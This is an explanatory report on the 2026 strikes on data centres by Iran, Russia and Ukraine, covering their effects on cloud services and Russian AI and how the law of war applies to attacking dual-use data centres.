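Amazon does support the American military. American forces used AI, including Anthropic's model Claude, to analyse intelligence and plan operations against Iran. According to the Georgia Tech analysis, when a member of the armed forces uses Claude, the computing usually happens in an Amazon Web Services cloud built for secret government data.

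However, that cloud was probably not in the Gulf. Amazon has separate cloud regions for the Pentagon. The Georgia Tech analysis also cites legal researchers who noted in March that cloud companies must keep American government and military data in the United States or on American bases. Moving such data to the Gulf would have needed special authorisation, and the researchers knew of none. The Intercept could not establish whether the damaged sites did military work, or whether their loss hindered any army.

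Iran's explanation also changed. On 2 April the Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations of Iranians, according to China Daily (2026). It called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, although Iran had hit three Amazon sites a month earlier. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (Euronews, 2026). It linked that attack to alleged American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power station. In another statement that month, it described its target as an intelligence data centre connected with American operations (NDTV, *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*). Tom's Hardware reported that the July attacks had no visible effect on Amazon's services because the company had moved its customers long before.

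These explanations are compatible, since a country can attack a site both because it is useful to the enemy and in retaliation. But they suggest that Amazon's nationality mattered at least as much as what its servers were doing.

The Georgia Tech analysis suggests other possible motives: punishing the UAE for its ties with the United States, alarming the world economy, or damaging the two countries' technology partnership. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that Iran may have wanted to achieve several effects at once, or simply to show what it could do.

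Iran may also have hit the data centres because they were easy targets. They were large and fairly fragile, and had no air defences of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and the defenders intercepted the vast majority. By early April, four of those that got through had struck data centres, while others had struck airports and hotels.

Iran probably chose Amazon deliberately, since drones are unlikely to have hit two of the company's three UAE zones within a day by accident. There is much less evidence that Iran chose those buildings for their military work. Amazon is a famous American company, and its undefended property in a country allied to the United States was an attractive target regardless of what its servers were used for.

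### Whether the attack changed warfare

According to the Georgia Tech analysis, the attack probably did not change the nature of war significantly. Spies and hackers had been attacking data centres for years. In 2024, for example, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a Russian data centre with military links. The Gulf strikes were different because they damaged buildings, and they were a small part of a much larger bombardment. However, governments now have to treat even data centres that do no military work as targets, according to the analysis.

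This seems about right. The outage affected companies with no buildings near the fire, but attacks on power stations also affect distant companies, and air forces have bombed power stations since the Second World War.

On 11 March a missile also hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. The United States or Israel apparently fired it, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited in the analysis. The analysis also predicted that data centres would be targets in future conflicts as armies came to depend more on AI. By October, Russia and Ukraine were striking each other's data centres.

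### Stargate UAE

Iran soon threatened other companies. On 11 March the semi-official Tasnim news agency listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including data centres belonging to Microsoft and Google. On 31 March Iranian state media named Apple, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and others as targets too. On 2 April they claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

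The Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE in a video, according to Just Security. Stargate UAE is a planned group of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and other American companies. It was to use a gigawatt of power, roughly 250 times as much as the average data centre, on a larger site called the UAE-US AI Campus. DW compares the project's area with Monaco's, about 2 square kilometres. The Council on Foreign Relations gives 26 square kilometres, probably for the whole campus.

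The UAE went ahead with its plans despite the threats, and in May it announced that it had received its first shipments of advanced Nvidia chips (The National, 2026). In the same article, Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, said he expected the region to consider underground data centres and pointed out that Ukraine had doubled its data centre capacity while under attack. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) disagreed with those in Washington who wanted to move AI work out of the Gulf.

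Ukraine's experience suggests that companies can build data centres during a war, but it is weaker evidence that they will want to build them in the UAE. Ukraine needs data centres for its own people, whereas the UAE wants to attract American AI companies, which can build elsewhere.

On 11 September, Reuters first reported the project review that the Council on Foreign Relations mentions. Citing unnamed sources, it said the UAE was revising its AI data centre plan after the Iranian attacks. The UAE was also considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

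The campus has stopped using the name Stargate for its first phase, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, but this may have little to do with Iran. OpenAI has also pulled back from Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the name from newer projects. The company told the newspaper that its work in the UAE was still making good progress. The UAE was already cautious before the war, when its AI minister spoke of measured expansion instead of building "blindly" ahead of demand. Iran's attacks seem to have changed the plans, but there is no good evidence that they ended the project.

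### New threats against data centres and cables

A ceasefire collapsed in the summer, and by 21 July Iran and the United States had been fighting directly for ten straight days. The fighting had stopped again by October, when Iranian officials began warning of what they would attack if it resumed. On 13 October Al Jazeera reported that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, had warned that data centres, AI facilities and internet cables across the region could be targets. Dominican Republic Post reprinted the article as *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026).

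Ten days later, two senior Iranian security officials told Reuters that Iran had drawn up detailed plans to attack undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel struck again. Iran had already said it could target seven major cables under the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf (The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026). *Iran threatens Gulf internet cables if war with US and Israel resumes* (Bishnu J, 2026) reported that the plans also cover obstructing repairs. Repair ships have to stay near the break while they work, so Iran could prolong an outage without cutting more cables. An Iranian propaganda video showed attacks of this kind (CircleID, *Iran Escalates Threats Against Gulf Undersea Internet Cables*).

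Iran wants to deter an attack, so it has reason to make these threats sound as alarming as possible. But it had also threatened American technology companies on 31 March, and the reported strike on Amazon in Bahrain came the next day. The experts Reuters consulted thought cutting the cables could slow internet access, banking and cloud services in the Gulf, but might have limited effect elsewhere.

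Cutting a cable leaves the data intact and the servers running, and people in Dubai could still reach a data centre in Dubai over land. The companies that followed Amazon's advice in March are more exposed to cable cuts. A Dubai bank that moved its app to Europe no longer has to worry about a drone hitting the servers, but its customers now depend on international links for every payment. If Iran cut the undersea cables, the bank would need enough capacity on other routes to keep its app working.

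## Autumn 2026: Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres

By September 2026 Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's refineries, power stations and ports. Late that month Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, mostly in Kyiv, and in October Ukraine hit five in Russia. Three of the five belonged to Yandex, which many Russians use for taxis, payments, maps and shopping.

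### Russia's strikes on Kyiv

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that tracks the fighting daily, dates the Russian campaign to mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) summarises ISW's assessment and lists the companies hit on the three worst days. On 23 September, strikes damaged data centres that held equipment for two internet providers, UTELS and Pavutyna. Ukraine's digital ministry said about 100,000 households in Kyiv had trouble getting online. Another provider reported damage to a large internet exchange, a building where companies connect their networks to pass traffic to each other. The provider's customers in the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions, far to the south-west, temporarily lost service.

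Overnight into 24 September, Russia destroyed a data centre that housed equipment for MiroHost, a web hosting company, and damaged the equipment of another host, CityHost.UA. Russia then struck data centres belonging to Datagroup and Cosmonova, both in Kyiv office buildings. Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites. Cosmonova had to shut down its site, which interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Meduza dates the Cosmonova strike to 26 September and The New Voice of Ukraine dates it to 25 September, perhaps because it happened overnight.

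The attack on 25 September killed at least three people in Kyiv's Solomianskyi district and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Three days later, Russian drones hit office buildings in Kyiv and Dnipro, and a strike set fire to a building of the National Academy of Sciences in Kyiv, killing one person. It is unclear whether data centres were the target that day. The telecoms company Ukrtelecom has an office near the academy, and officials in Dnipro did not name the companies in the building hit there.

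The figure of at least six damaged data centres comes from *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* (Nhamo, 2026), an opinion piece in The Zimbabwean. The piece names five operators: MiroHost, Parkovy, Datagroup, UTELS and Pavutyna. Cosmonova, which it does not name, would be the sixth, so the figure looks sound and may be low.

### Moscow's "digital detox"

On 26 September Russia's Defence Ministry justified the strikes by saying that the data centres processed and passed on intelligence for Ukraine's army, Meduza reported. A day later the ministry posted a drone picture captioned "Digital detox" and added "Mandatory!". It also said its Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shaheds that hit Amazon, had struck two more data centres in Kyiv. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) named their operators as Omega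 Telecom and the mobile company Kyivstar. According to the ministry, the centres supplied fast internet to Ukrainian troops, who would now lose it.

The ministry gave intelligence processing as its reason on one day and internet access for soldiers on another. Few data centres do the specialised military work of processing intelligence, but almost any provider in a country at war supplies internet access to soldiers. Regardless of the legal merit of either reason, the second would cover most of Ukraine's network.

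Nhamo points out that Moscow offered no evidence for its claims. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no sign of damage to military communications or government networks. Ukraine would be unlikely to disclose such damage, so his statement isn't strong evidence. ISW believes Russia was mainly trying to hurt Ukraine's economy. Russia's ground offensives had failed that year, and ISW thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win. The damage that outsiders could see, to household internet, websites and television, fits that explanation better than the ministry's.

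### Ukraine's strikes in October

Ukraine struck back on 8 October at Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region south-east of Moscow. NASA's fire-monitoring maps showed a blaze there shortly after 2 a.m., according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex said a drone attack had caused a fire at its data centre and that nobody was hurt. The Russian news agency Interfax carried almost the same statement but referred to the drone attack and fire as "an incident". By evening Yandex still did not know whether it could restore the damaged equipment.

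A day later, drones hit Yandex's data centre in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow, and disabled several modules. Yandex had once called this its most powerful data centre in Russia. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 63 megawatts and its grid connection as 49 megawatts, about twice what the chips in a large European AI factory would need.

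On 11 October Ukraine struck a third Yandex site, in Vladimir, east of Moscow. It struck a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo, on the Volga, on 14 October, and one in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte on 18 October. These dates come from the Associated Press's *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

The regional governor said the Balakovo attack had damaged several residential buildings and killed one person, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank confirmed the strike and said all its systems were working normally. *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, quotes the Russian military blogger Alexander Kots praising the bank as an example of how owners can protect their assets. Other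 commentators also contrasted Sberbank with Yandex, whose taxi and food delivery businesses had reported disruption.

That comparison is unfair to Yandex, because Sberbank was still building the Balakovo site. The supercomputer planned for it was not due to start operating until 2027. Customers don't notice damage to a data centre that isn't serving them yet, so the lack of disruption at Sberbank is poor evidence that it had better defences.

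### Whether Ukraine was aiming at the factory in Sasovo

The Sasovo data centre occupies part of a machine-tool plant called Sasta. Arms makers need machine tools, so Ukraine could have had a reason to attack the plant even if it had held no servers. Nhamo, writing four days after the strike, thought it was still unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the plant or the data centre. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy did not settle the question when he said that Ukraine "always responds in kind" and mentioned that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres.

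The strikes that followed make the factory a less likely target. Ukraine hit three Yandex sites in four days, and then data centres belonging to two other companies. A campaign against factories would be unlikely to hit all of these by accident. Ukraine may still have aimed at the factory on the first night, seen how much of the Russian internet stopped working, and then gone after the other sites. But that would have left only about a day to plan the Kaluga strike, so a series planned from the start is the simpler explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

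Nhamo thinks the ambiguity doesn't matter, because a warhead that can burn a factory can also burn the servers inside it. It didn't matter to Yandex's customers, who lost their service either way, but it does matter for judging what Ukraine intended. Other companies that have put servers in industrial plants because the space was cheap face the same risk. According to the town's administration, Yandex had spent only about $75 million on the Sasovo site over eleven years.

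### What stopped working, and for how long

The Sasovo data centre was an entire availability zone of Yandex Cloud, and on 8 October Yandex listed that zone as completely unavailable. Yandex told customers to move their work to other zones and limited the creation of new virtual machines, much as AWS had done in the UAE. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet outages, measured Yandex's network connectivity that day at around 70% of normal, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026).

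Users had trouble opening the websites of Russian Railways, Avito (classified ads), Cian (property) and several news outlets, and Yandex's online storage and document services had problems. After the later strikes, the disruption spread to payments, online orders and taxi rides. Pavel Belyavskiy, a taxi driver who gets work through Yandex's app, told the Associated Press that he waited a long time for passengers and then cancelled because he had no way to contact them. A Moscow resident could not collect an order from Yandex's online shop. Some commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. The Council on Foreign Relations says people also had difficulty sending email and navigating the streets.

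Most of these reports describe problems without measuring them, so they don't show how many payments or journeys failed. NetBlocks' figure is a measurement, but it covers only the first day, before the strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir.

Yandex had practised for an accident that would disable one of its data centres, but the strikes hit three. That was at least half of its total, which the Associated Press puts at six and Antoniuk and Reuters at five. The three sites were hundreds of kilometres apart, much farther than the 100 km that AWS allows between zones. That distance would have kept a single flood or power cut from affecting them all, but all three were within reach of Ukrainian drones.

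Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by moving the work to other data centres in Russia. But on 22 October, two weeks after the first strike, the Associated Press was still reporting problems with banking, online shopping, taxis and Yandex's voice assistant, Alisa. By 11 November, Yandex and the other companies had restored most services, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

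The buildings will take much longer. Full repairs could take up to six months, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited by The Moscow Times. If that is right, the work will still be unfinished in early December and could go on until the spring of 2027. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, doubted that Yandex could repair everything even in a year.

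The Moscow Times estimates that the sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. The figure comes from its 12 October article, published before the strikes in Balakovo and St Petersburg, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. The loss might have been manageable if the work had been spread evenly over many companies, but it was concentrated in Yandex. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, described Yandex as Uber, Amazon and Google "rolled into one", with everything in a few buildings.

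### The data Yandex lost

On 10 November Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. It could not recover the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

It is not quite clear what the percentage refers to. Meduza takes it as a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, while The Moscow Times takes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. If, for example, half of all customer data was in the damaged buildings, The Moscow Times's reading would mean a loss of 1.42% of the total. The percentage also doesn't show how many customers lost data. A few companies with huge archives could account for most of the loss, or thousands of small ones could have lost everything they had.

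Either way, this is an enormous loss by industry standards. A loss of 2.84% is about one gigabyte in 35, while Amazon designs its S3 storage to lose about one object in 100 billion a year. The two figures measure different things, since Amazon's is a design target for one storage service, and some of Yandex's customers were probably using storage that was not designed to survive the loss of a building.

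A change Yandex has since made supports this. In *Яндекс сообщил о потере 2,84% данных Yandex Cloud*, Ananyeva (2026) reported for the Russian state news site Vesti that Yandex now switches on backups by default when a customer creates a virtual machine. A virtual machine's disk is normally stored in one zone, so a customer who doesn't pay for a backup has only that copy. Yandex has also opened new availability zones and is keeping their locations secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

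Yandex blames customers for the missing backups, and according to Ananyeva, those who had made backups recovered everything. Amazon's customers in Bahrain fared worse, since they could lose data even if they had spread it over several zones. But most people keep the default settings, and Yandex could have made backups the default before the strikes.

### Why Ukraine lost less

Ukraine lost one data centre and had at least five others damaged, but Datagroup and Cosmonova said they had kept all their customers' data. Cosmonova had copies in several places. These are the companies' own statements, and they do not cover MiroHost, which had equipment in the building that Russia destroyed.

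The damage was smaller partly because the Ukrainian internet has no equivalent of Yandex. Thousands of providers run their own networks, and a strike on one building usually cuts off only the customers of the companies inside it. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy on defence technology, considers it unlikely that Russia could disconnect the whole country this way. But ISW expects the strikes to make internet access more expensive, because providers have to repair or replace what they lose.

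The other reason is that Ukraine had been keeping important records in allied European countries since 2022. Russia required companies to store data at home, as Ukraine had required of government bodies until the week before the invasion. Reiners said the Russian rule made the country's data easier to destroy. The rule may well protect data from foreign governments and courts, but it also keeps every copy within Ukraine's range.

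Klimarev, a critic of the government's internet controls, predicted that Russian companies would now move their computing to Europe and that the government would have to relax those controls. Klimarev thought the strikes had saved the Russian internet from isolation. The prediction is bold, because a Russian bank would need both permission from Moscow and a European company willing to serve it. Yandex's secret new zones also suggest that at least one large company would rather hide its servers than send its customers abroad.

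### The effect on Russian AI

Yandex uses its three supercomputers to train AI models, including YandexGPT, which many of its products use. Two were in Sasovo, and Reuters reported that the three damaged sites together housed all three machines. The supercomputers use A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020 and has since replaced with faster ones.

The Associated Press says the best machine, Chervonenkis, was ranked 19th in the world, while Reuters says 101st. Both can be right, because Chervonenkis entered the list of the top 500 supercomputers in 2021 and the list changes twice a year. A drop of more than 80 places in five years also shows how far Yandex had fallen behind before the first drone strike.

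It is uncertain whether Ukraine destroyed these machines. Yandex had not disclosed the extent of the damage by 22 October. Satellite images indicate severe damage to the data centres, and Klimarev thought it unlikely that much of the equipment had survived, since soot alone can ruin electronics. But a large data centre has many separate halls, and Yandex said the strike in Kaluga had disabled only some of the modules.

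If the supercomputers are gone, Yandex's main loss is the means to train its next model. A finished model is a set of files, which a company can copy to another site and run on other machines. Training a new one requires a large number of chips in one place. Western sanctions prohibit the sale of these chips to Russia, so buyers rely on intermediaries who are willing to take the risk and who charge a lot. Yandex could restore its previous capacity with about a third as many chips if it bought Nvidia's H100, which does roughly three times as many of the relevant calculations per second as the older A100.

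Chinese chips are another option, and Sberbank has been in talks to buy some. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the bank, says the bigger obstacle is CUDA, the Nvidia software platform most AI developers use. Programs written for CUDA don't run on Chinese chips without further work.

Sberbank, the maker of the GigaChat model, is the other leading Russian developer, and the strikes seem to have harmed it less. The better of its two working supercomputers, which is in Moscow and also uses A100s, ranks 167th in the world and was not at any of the five sites. Sberbank may have lost time on the machine it planned in Balakovo, but how much depends on whether the expensive chips had already arrived, which the bank has not said.

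Klimarev was right that Russia is "far behind in the AI race", but the attacks he blamed are not the main cause. Two weeks before the strikes in Balakovo, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said the biggest reason Russia lags the United States and China is the difficulty of buying modern chips. Sberbank puts the gap at up to nine months, but it sells AI and has a reason to make the gap look small. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years.

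The most convincing assessment is from the Council on Foreign Relations, which expects the strikes to set Russia back further but to have very little effect on the global race. Russia's models were not close to the leading ones, so destroying all of Yandex's supercomputers would not change who leads or when the leaders reach the next stage. Yandex itself could fall another year or more behind if Klimarev is right about how long the chips would take to replace.

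### Zelenskyy's claim about bots

Zelenskyy also suggested that bots, automated accounts that pose as people, had become less active on social media after the strikes on Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this claim.

The claim could be true, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts needs servers, and a Russian operator might rent them from Yandex. But an account that pretends to be American or German works better from a server abroad, since social media companies can see roughly where a connection comes from. Any fall in activity could also have come from platforms deleting fake accounts in large batches, as they sometimes do, or from real Russians posting less because they couldn't get online that week. Zelenskyy also had an interest in persuading foreign voters that Ukraine's drones had helped them. Without counts of the same accounts before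 and after 8 October, there is little reason to believe the claim.

### Counting the attacks

NBC News estimated that there had been 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, a figure CEOBS calls conservative. CEOBS repeats the total without listing the attacks. The incidents known individually by that date included the three Amazon sites in March, the Bank Sepah data centre in Tehran, the reported second strike on Amazon in Bahrain in April, six data centres in Ukraine and four in Russia, for a total of 15. Another four are based on the attacker's claims: Iran's about Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in July, and Russia's about Omega Telecom and Kyivstar.

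Even 19 is well short of 27. NBC may have found attacks that drew less attention, counted repeated strikes on the same site separately, or started counting before 2026. Any of these would be reasonable, but they lead to different totals, so a later count is comparable only if it follows the same rules. The VKontakte strike came one day too late to be included.

The total shows that attacks on data centres are no longer isolated incidents. But it is a poor measure of the harm they cause, because it counts an unfinished building in Balakovo the same as a site whose loss disrupted payments across Russia.

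### The attempted arson in Vilnius

On 18 October, the day of the VKontakte strike, someone reportedly tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania. Some claimed that Russia had commissioned the attack. Lithuania is a NATO member and is not at war with Russia, so if Russia were proven to have ordered the attack, it would be a different kind of event from the strikes in Kyiv or Sasovo.

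CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely after Starlink equipment than the servers. Ukraine's forces depend heavily on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, at the front. CEOBS still counts the incident as a sign that data centres have become targets for "hybrid" attacks, meaning sabotage and other hostile acts short of open war. That conclusion is too strong if CEOBS is right about the Starlink equipment, because the attackers might have chosen any warehouse that held it. The incident does show that simple arson can threaten a data centre in a country that no drone has attacked.

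### Smoke from burning data centres

CEOBS is mainly concerned about what people nearby breathe when a data centre burns. In its post, Eoghan Darbyshire calls the pollution risks new and poorly understood, and notes that coverage of the attacks has focused on lost services. Darbyshire expects the problem to grow as attacks become more frequent and companies build more data centres, many close to large populations.

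Smoke from a burning data centre might contain toxic substances from the equipment inside. Cables often have PVC insulation, which gives off hydrogen chloride when it burns and can produce dioxins, a group of toxic, long-lasting chemicals. Burning lithium-ion batteries release hydrogen fluoride, which damages the lungs, and older backup batteries contain lead. Circuit boards contain metals and flame retardants. Water from fire hoses can wash some of these substances into drains and soil.

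Data centres also store diesel for their generators. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a 10-megawatt data centre that keeps enough fuel for one day needs about 60,000 litres, or around two road tankers. A refinery holds far more, and a refinery fire will usually produce much more smoke. But refineries tend to stand apart from housing, whereas the Datagroup and Cosmonova sites were in office buildings in the middle of Kyiv.

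The danger from each fire depended on how much equipment burned, how hot the fire became and which way the wind blew, so it can't be judged from a list of materials alone. Researchers would need samples of air, soil and run-off water taken close to the building during the fire or soon after, which are hard to collect in a city still under attack.

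## When the law of war allows an attack on a data centre

The main rules on what armed forces may attack come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. These rules apply equally to the country that started a war and the one defending itself. In their Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes, the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt therefore set aside whether Iran had any right to attack the UAE and Bahrain, and considered only whether its drones could lawfully hit the data centres.

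*Where the Environment Sits*, from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, points out that the treaty binds Russia and Ukraine in their war with each other because both have joined it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined. The UAE and Bahrain have, but the treaty governs only fighting between its members, so Iran's attacks on them come under customary law, the rules that bind every state because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

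The central rules are much the same in both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the treaty's definition of a military objective as customary law in all armed conflicts, according to *Military objectives*, a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia.

### The two-part definition of a military objective

Under Article 52, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and armed forces may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

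A data centre's nature and location rarely matter, unless an army built it or it stands on a base. "Use" means what the enemy does with it now, and "purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with it later. According to Just Security's analysis, storing intelligence, planning operations and running military AI all count as effective contributions to military action. In its example, storing personnel files on park rangers would not count, even though the rangers work for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

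Past military use does not make a data centre a lawful target either. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana, and American forces reportedly used the model in the war with Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the site could be a target if it was still training the model for military operations, for example by improving how it classifies objects, but not just because it had trained the model before the war.

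An effective contribution is fairly easy to show, so the second condition, that the attack must offer a military advantage, usually matters more. Davit Khachatryan's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) does not count economic gains, psychological gains or the general aim of pushing an enemy into negotiations as military advantages. It follows Schmitt's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026).

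Lawyers disagree about how backups affect the military advantage of destroying an army's data. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, think that destroying one server full of satellite images might bring no definite advantage if other servers hold the same images (*Dual-Purpose Objects*, Lieber Institute, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that an attacker should assess the advantage as if there were no backups. Klonowska and Schmitt think the advantage is still definite but smaller, which makes civilian harm harder to justify. Their approach seems the most workable, because an army with two copies left is worse off than one with three, though perhaps not by much.

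The law of war classes a dual-use building as either a civilian object or a military objective. In the prevailing view, once its military use meets both conditions, the whole building is a military objective, including the parts that serve civilians.

### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand, regardless of the outcome. There is no agreed formula for weighing lives against military gains.

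For a data centre, the biggest disagreement is over the civilian servers inside. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot hit one part of a building without damaging the rest, damage to the civilian parts does not count as civilian harm. The ICRC holds that it does. Under both views, civilian harm includes harm to people in the building, damage to neighbouring homes, and any indirect harm that ends in death, injury or physical damage, as when patients die because their hospital has lost its records. It does not include mere inconvenience. Klonowska and Schmitt would not count Dubai residents' trouble with their bank accounts unless it led to something like severe hunger.

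Technicians at a data centre are normally civilians, so the attacker must count harm to them as civilian harm too. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns technology companies that an enemy might claim that staff who refine an AI model for choosing targets are doing so. Replacing broken fans in the same building is much less directly connected to the fighting.

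Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Truth Hounds (2026), a Ukrainian human rights group, lists these duties in a report on strikes that the attackers could not redirect or cancel after launch. Hacking a data centre might cut off the army's access without starting a fire. If the military servers are in one hall and the attacker can hit that hall alone, it must do so.

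The defender also has duties. Article 58 requires states, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and protect civilians from the effects of attacks. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army that needs a commercial provider can put its work in separate buildings or its own modules. If that is impossible, it can avoid sites that serve hospitals and banks.

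Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, compare putting military work in a civilian data centre to building a munitions factory in a residential area. They think states have a duty to separate the two physically. That duty applies only as far as separation is feasible. Israel argues that large technology companies give its army computing it could not get from state data centres alone, and Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can currently separate military from civilian work.

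The best time to separate military computing from civilians is before a war. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres may determine the risk to civilians later. But if a state ignores its duty to keep the two apart, its enemy must still observe proportionality and take precautions.

### One building with four customers

A data centre might have 1,000 racks of servers, of which a bank rents 500, a ministry 300, a hospital 150 and an army logistics unit 50. The unit uses its racks to plan deliveries of fuel and ammunition to the front. This use clearly makes an effective contribution to military action.

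Suppose the delivery plans exist only in this building and the army is about to launch an offensive. Losing them for three days would leave its tanks short of fuel. That would give the attacker a definite advantage, so the whole building is a military objective, although 95% of the racks are civilian. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker has to consider the technicians on duty, the neighbours and the hospital's patients. On the ICRC's view, it must also consider the 950 civilian racks. If the hospital has copies elsewhere and few people are in or near the building, the strike could be lawful on both views.

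If the army's software instead switches to a data centre in another city within a minute, the fuel still arrives on time. Alcala and Nasu's reasoning suggests that the building may no longer be a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt's reasoning suggests that it probably still is, but that even modest civilian harm would be excessive. On either view, the attacker should not attack the building.

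That changes again if the attacker plans to hit both cities on the same night. Casey Biggerstaff, another West Point lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026) that an attacker may judge the advantage in its broader context, and that the advantage may build up gradually. The attacker would then also have to consider the civilian harm in both cities.

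The army's share of the racks can matter less than what its racks hold. A lawyer who spoke to Meduza about Ukraine's strikes on the warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, thought a warehouse was not a lawful target if weapons made up a negligible share of the goods. This makes sense for warehouses, because ten crates of drones are worth about ten times as much to an army as one. But five racks that hold the only delivery plan can be worth more than 600 that hold old payroll records. The share does still affect the ICRC's calculation. If the army rented 600 racks instead of 50, the strike would destroy 400 civilian racks instead of 950.

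The hospital could affect the legal result most. If it has no copy of its patients' drug records, doctors may give the wrong doses, and the attacker must consider the likely deaths. Stopping an offensive might outweigh a few deaths, but delaying one convoy would not. The bank's customers may be unable to make payments for a week, but this might not change the legal result. The ministry is harder to judge because the harm depends on what it does. If it issues fishing licences, its loss is an inconvenience, but if it runs the city's water pumps, people could fall ill.

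The attacker only has to consider harm that it can foresee. Article 57 limits how far a commander can rely on ignorance, because it requires the commander to try to find out who depends on the building. But data centres rarely publish lists of their customers, so even a diligent attacker could miss a hospital that depends on one.

### Military contracts with cloud companies

The argument for treating commercial data centres as targets starts with how much armies now rely on them. The Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to RUSI. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, with data centres in Des Moines, Iowa, and in Northern Virginia. Kalpouzos considers any data centre that supports the contract a lawful target in a war with the United States.

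In other cases, armies share a provider's services with civilians. Google says the Pentagon uses its general public cloud as well as networks disconnected from the internet. Under Project Nimbus, Amazon and Google serve Israel's civilian agencies, its defence ministry and state-owned arms companies. The Israeli army reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the intelligence unit responsible in 2025. Moffet and Travers add that Microsoft and Amazon have worked with Britain's defence ministry since 2021 on StormCloud, a network linking soldiers with commanders and drones. They also report that NATO signed a contract with Google Cloud in November 2025.

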